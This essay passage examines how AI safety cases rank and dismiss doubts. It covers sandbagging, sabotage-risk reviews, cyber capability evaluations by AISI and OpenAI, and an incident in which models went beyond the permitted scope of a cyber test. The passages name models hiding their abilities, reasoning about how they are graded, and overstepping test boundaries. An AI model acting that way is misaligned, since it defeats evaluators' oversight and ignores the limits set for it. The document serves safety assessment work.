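Impact hardly affects the score, because its values are about a tenth the size of the probabilities or less. A third doubt that was 70 percent likely to be true, had no impact and needed an effort of only 0.3 would score 2.33 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in size and advise teams to check how the results change with different weights.

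Giving impact more weight creates another problem, because the team calculates impact from the same confidence estimates that the doubts challenge. The example assumes 60 percent confidence in one-day detection, rising to 85 percent if the team refutes the detection doubt. If an overconfident team started at 80 percent instead, refuting the doubt would add only 5 points, and the doubt's impact on the whole claim would fall from 0.07 to about 0.01. The impact of the shutdown doubt would rise to about 0.03. A team ranking doubts by impact alone would therefore put the detection doubt second because it was overconfident about detection.

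The formula also has no term for how much harm would follow if the doubt were true. This matters for sandbagging. A doubt with a 19 percent probability would score only 0.45, even with the same impact and effort as the detection doubt. But if a model can hide its abilities, every test result in the safety case is suspect.

One of the eight defeaters is that commercial pressure may bias the evaluators. The same pressure could affect whoever estimates the probabilities and the effort. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to look for defeaters, and it would make sense to have them do the scoring too. The formula would help because an outsider who disagrees with a number can change it and see whether the order changes.

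### What happened to the two doubts

Barrett and colleagues think the detection doubt is quite likely to be true, since attackers work hard to avoid detection. To show how Assurance 2.0 treats a residual doubt, they assume that only a minor part of the detection doubt remains, which is that the developer would detect attacks but possibly late.

However, if detection takes three weeks, the whole process takes 27 days, and the claim about damage in seven days no longer helps. To accept the doubt as residual, assessors would also have to estimate its risk, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an attack that is unknown by definition is hard to estimate. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that a new kind of attack does less damage even if nobody spots it quickly.

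For the shutdown doubt, they suggest an independent authority to oversee the decision to take the model offline. The ranking could leave the team too little time to set this up. Suppose the detection doubt takes 12 working days to resolve, the shutdown doubt takes 16, and 20 remain before release. If the team resolves the detection doubt first, it will be only halfway through the shutdown doubt at release.

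Under Assurance 2.0 the case would then be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues accept this, so in principle the team uses their ranking only to decide when to address each doubt. But they also say that the team should register any doubts it cannot "readily" address as residual. A doubt can be hard to address without being a small risk. The shutdown doubt is hard to address because a rehearsal costs the company little, while a real shutdown might cost it a fortune. That difficulty pushes the doubt down the list, and at the deadline the team could also use it as an excuse to accept the doubt.

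A team can avoid this by keeping the label "not investigated" on any doubt it hasn't reached. Whoever approves the release would then have to accept the doubt openly or wait eight more days.

### Judgements that went out of date

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged the credibility of two doubts. They wrote that it was still speculative whether future models could lead to novel kinds of attack, and that current models were "very unlikely" to be capable of sandbagging. Both judgements were reasonable at the time, and their wording tied them to the models that existed then.

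Staff at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, helped write the template. In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports its results for a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to AISI, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

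AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one, but it concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network. A developer could hardly argue that such a model is unable to help with a conventional attack.

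The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerned industrial control systems. In the same report, AISI warned against using this failure to set aside the concern that the model could attack such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part.

The judgement would have lasted about a month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. The earlier version had completed the company network in 3 of 10, but that difference alone is weak evidence that the newer version is more capable. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts were going to succeed, the newer version would get six or more of the nine about 18 percent of the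 time. Completing Cooling Tower matters more for an inability argument, because a single success can refute it.

A developer that reviews its dismissed doubts only when it releases a new model could therefore have missed this change. AISI says notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. They can also come from giving a model more computation, since Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest amount AISI allowed.

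### Putting a date on a dismissal

Trends in AI capabilities give assessors a rough idea of how long they can keep setting a doubt aside. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could reliably complete tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes.

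Suppose a developer at that level sets aside a doubt about tasks that take an expert about two hours. Two hours is three doublings away, so the developer could set the doubt aside for 24 months under the November estimate but only 14 under the February one. Mythos Preview and another model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, so the developer should probably schedule the review well before 14 months, and hold it sooner if a new result breaks the trend.

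The judgement about sandbagging also needs another look. Goemans and colleagues thought that a scheming model could not get around further training by evaluators without a sudden jump in capability, and that steady trends would be some evidence against such a jump. AISI doesn't know whether the two models that beat its trends are a one-off. Its results don't show that any model is sandbagging, because its tasks measure cyber skills rather than the ability to deceive evaluators, but they weaken one reason for setting the doubt aside.

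Newer evidence comes from the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes models that reason about how they will be graded. It adds that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside findings about whether the model knows it is being tested. A model has to know this to choose to do badly only in tests, though it may know and still do its best. The 19 percent from the simulated panel is therefore a poor guide to how much attention this doubt deserves now.

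### Irrelevant doubts can become relevant

An inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards, so doubts about whether the safeguards work are irrelevant to it. Those doubts start to matter as soon as the model becomes capable of causing the harm.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It did so the day after reaching that conclusion, whereas TEPCO had responded to a similar warning by asking for more research. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened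 the protections against harmful cyber actions.

Goemans and colleagues call an argument that relies on such protections a *control argument*. Anyone moving from an inability argument to a control argument should revisit the doubts they set aside as irrelevant, because those about safeguards now matter most.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular found that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A narrower safety claim, limited to hardened targets, would therefore have some support for now, but it would not cover the many organisations whose systems are not hardened.

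OpenAI also investigated a doubt that it could have used to dismiss a worrying result. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training, in which case it could be less dangerous than its score suggested. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Without the new test, an outside reader could not easily have shown that the perfect score wasn't the result of leaked answers.

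Withdrawing a dangerous model also achieves less once others can get a similar one. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading freely downloadable model was 4 to 7 months behind the best models in cyber capability. The seven-day plan covers only the developer's own model, so the claim that it limits the damage needs rechecking whenever that gap narrows.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

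Anthropic has let METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, review several of its risk reports. The reports concern what models might do on their own rather than how criminals might use them, but they show how a developer can respond to an outsider's doubts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. This is a sensible way to decide when the assessment expires, because anyone can check whether a new model is within the scope.

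For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR saw the unredacted report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. Both reviews have an appendix explaining how they differ.

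METR followed the same procedure with Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from a model that automates research and development. It raised two doubts in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

| METR's doubt | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| People's answers to surveys like the one Anthropic used are often poorly calibrated | The evidence |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely | The inference |

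The doubt about speed resembles the third sensor fault in Assurance 2.0. Even if Anthropic is right that its model can't replace a team of researchers, the model might still add to the danger if it lets the team work three times as fast. More evidence that the model can't replace the team would not resolve this doubt.

METR's updated review took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make but still included both doubts, so METR didn't think those changes would settle them. Anthropic can still accept the doubts, answer them or set them aside, but readers need to know which it chose and why. A developer could tell them by replying to each doubt in the next version of its report, with a reason wherever it made no change.

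METR's review is far better than QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod safety case, but METR reviews the developer's argument rather than building its own. It noticed that Anthropic had left out partial automation, but it might miss a future omission.

METR also limited its conclusions to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The original version of its review concerned Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The reviewers noted in a footnote that the argument they were checking did not cover their client's newest model.

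### Tests in which models went out of bounds

Some doubts about cyber evaluations concern the tests themselves. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's model. The test took place on simulated networks, and the instructions specified which networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

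The events alone don't show whether this was another dismissed warning. It was a failure of filtering only if someone raised the possibility beforehand and the team dropped it. If nobody had thought of it, the team needed to search for doubts more thoroughly. If the team took the possibility seriously but relied on written instructions to prevent it, the precaution was too weak.

The list of forbidden systems shows that the testers had thought about where the boundary should be. They could have written it without anyone asking what would happen if a model ignored that boundary, since testers give human security experts similar lists. A dated record of the concerns raised while planning the test, and the team's decision on each, would show whether anyone had asked.
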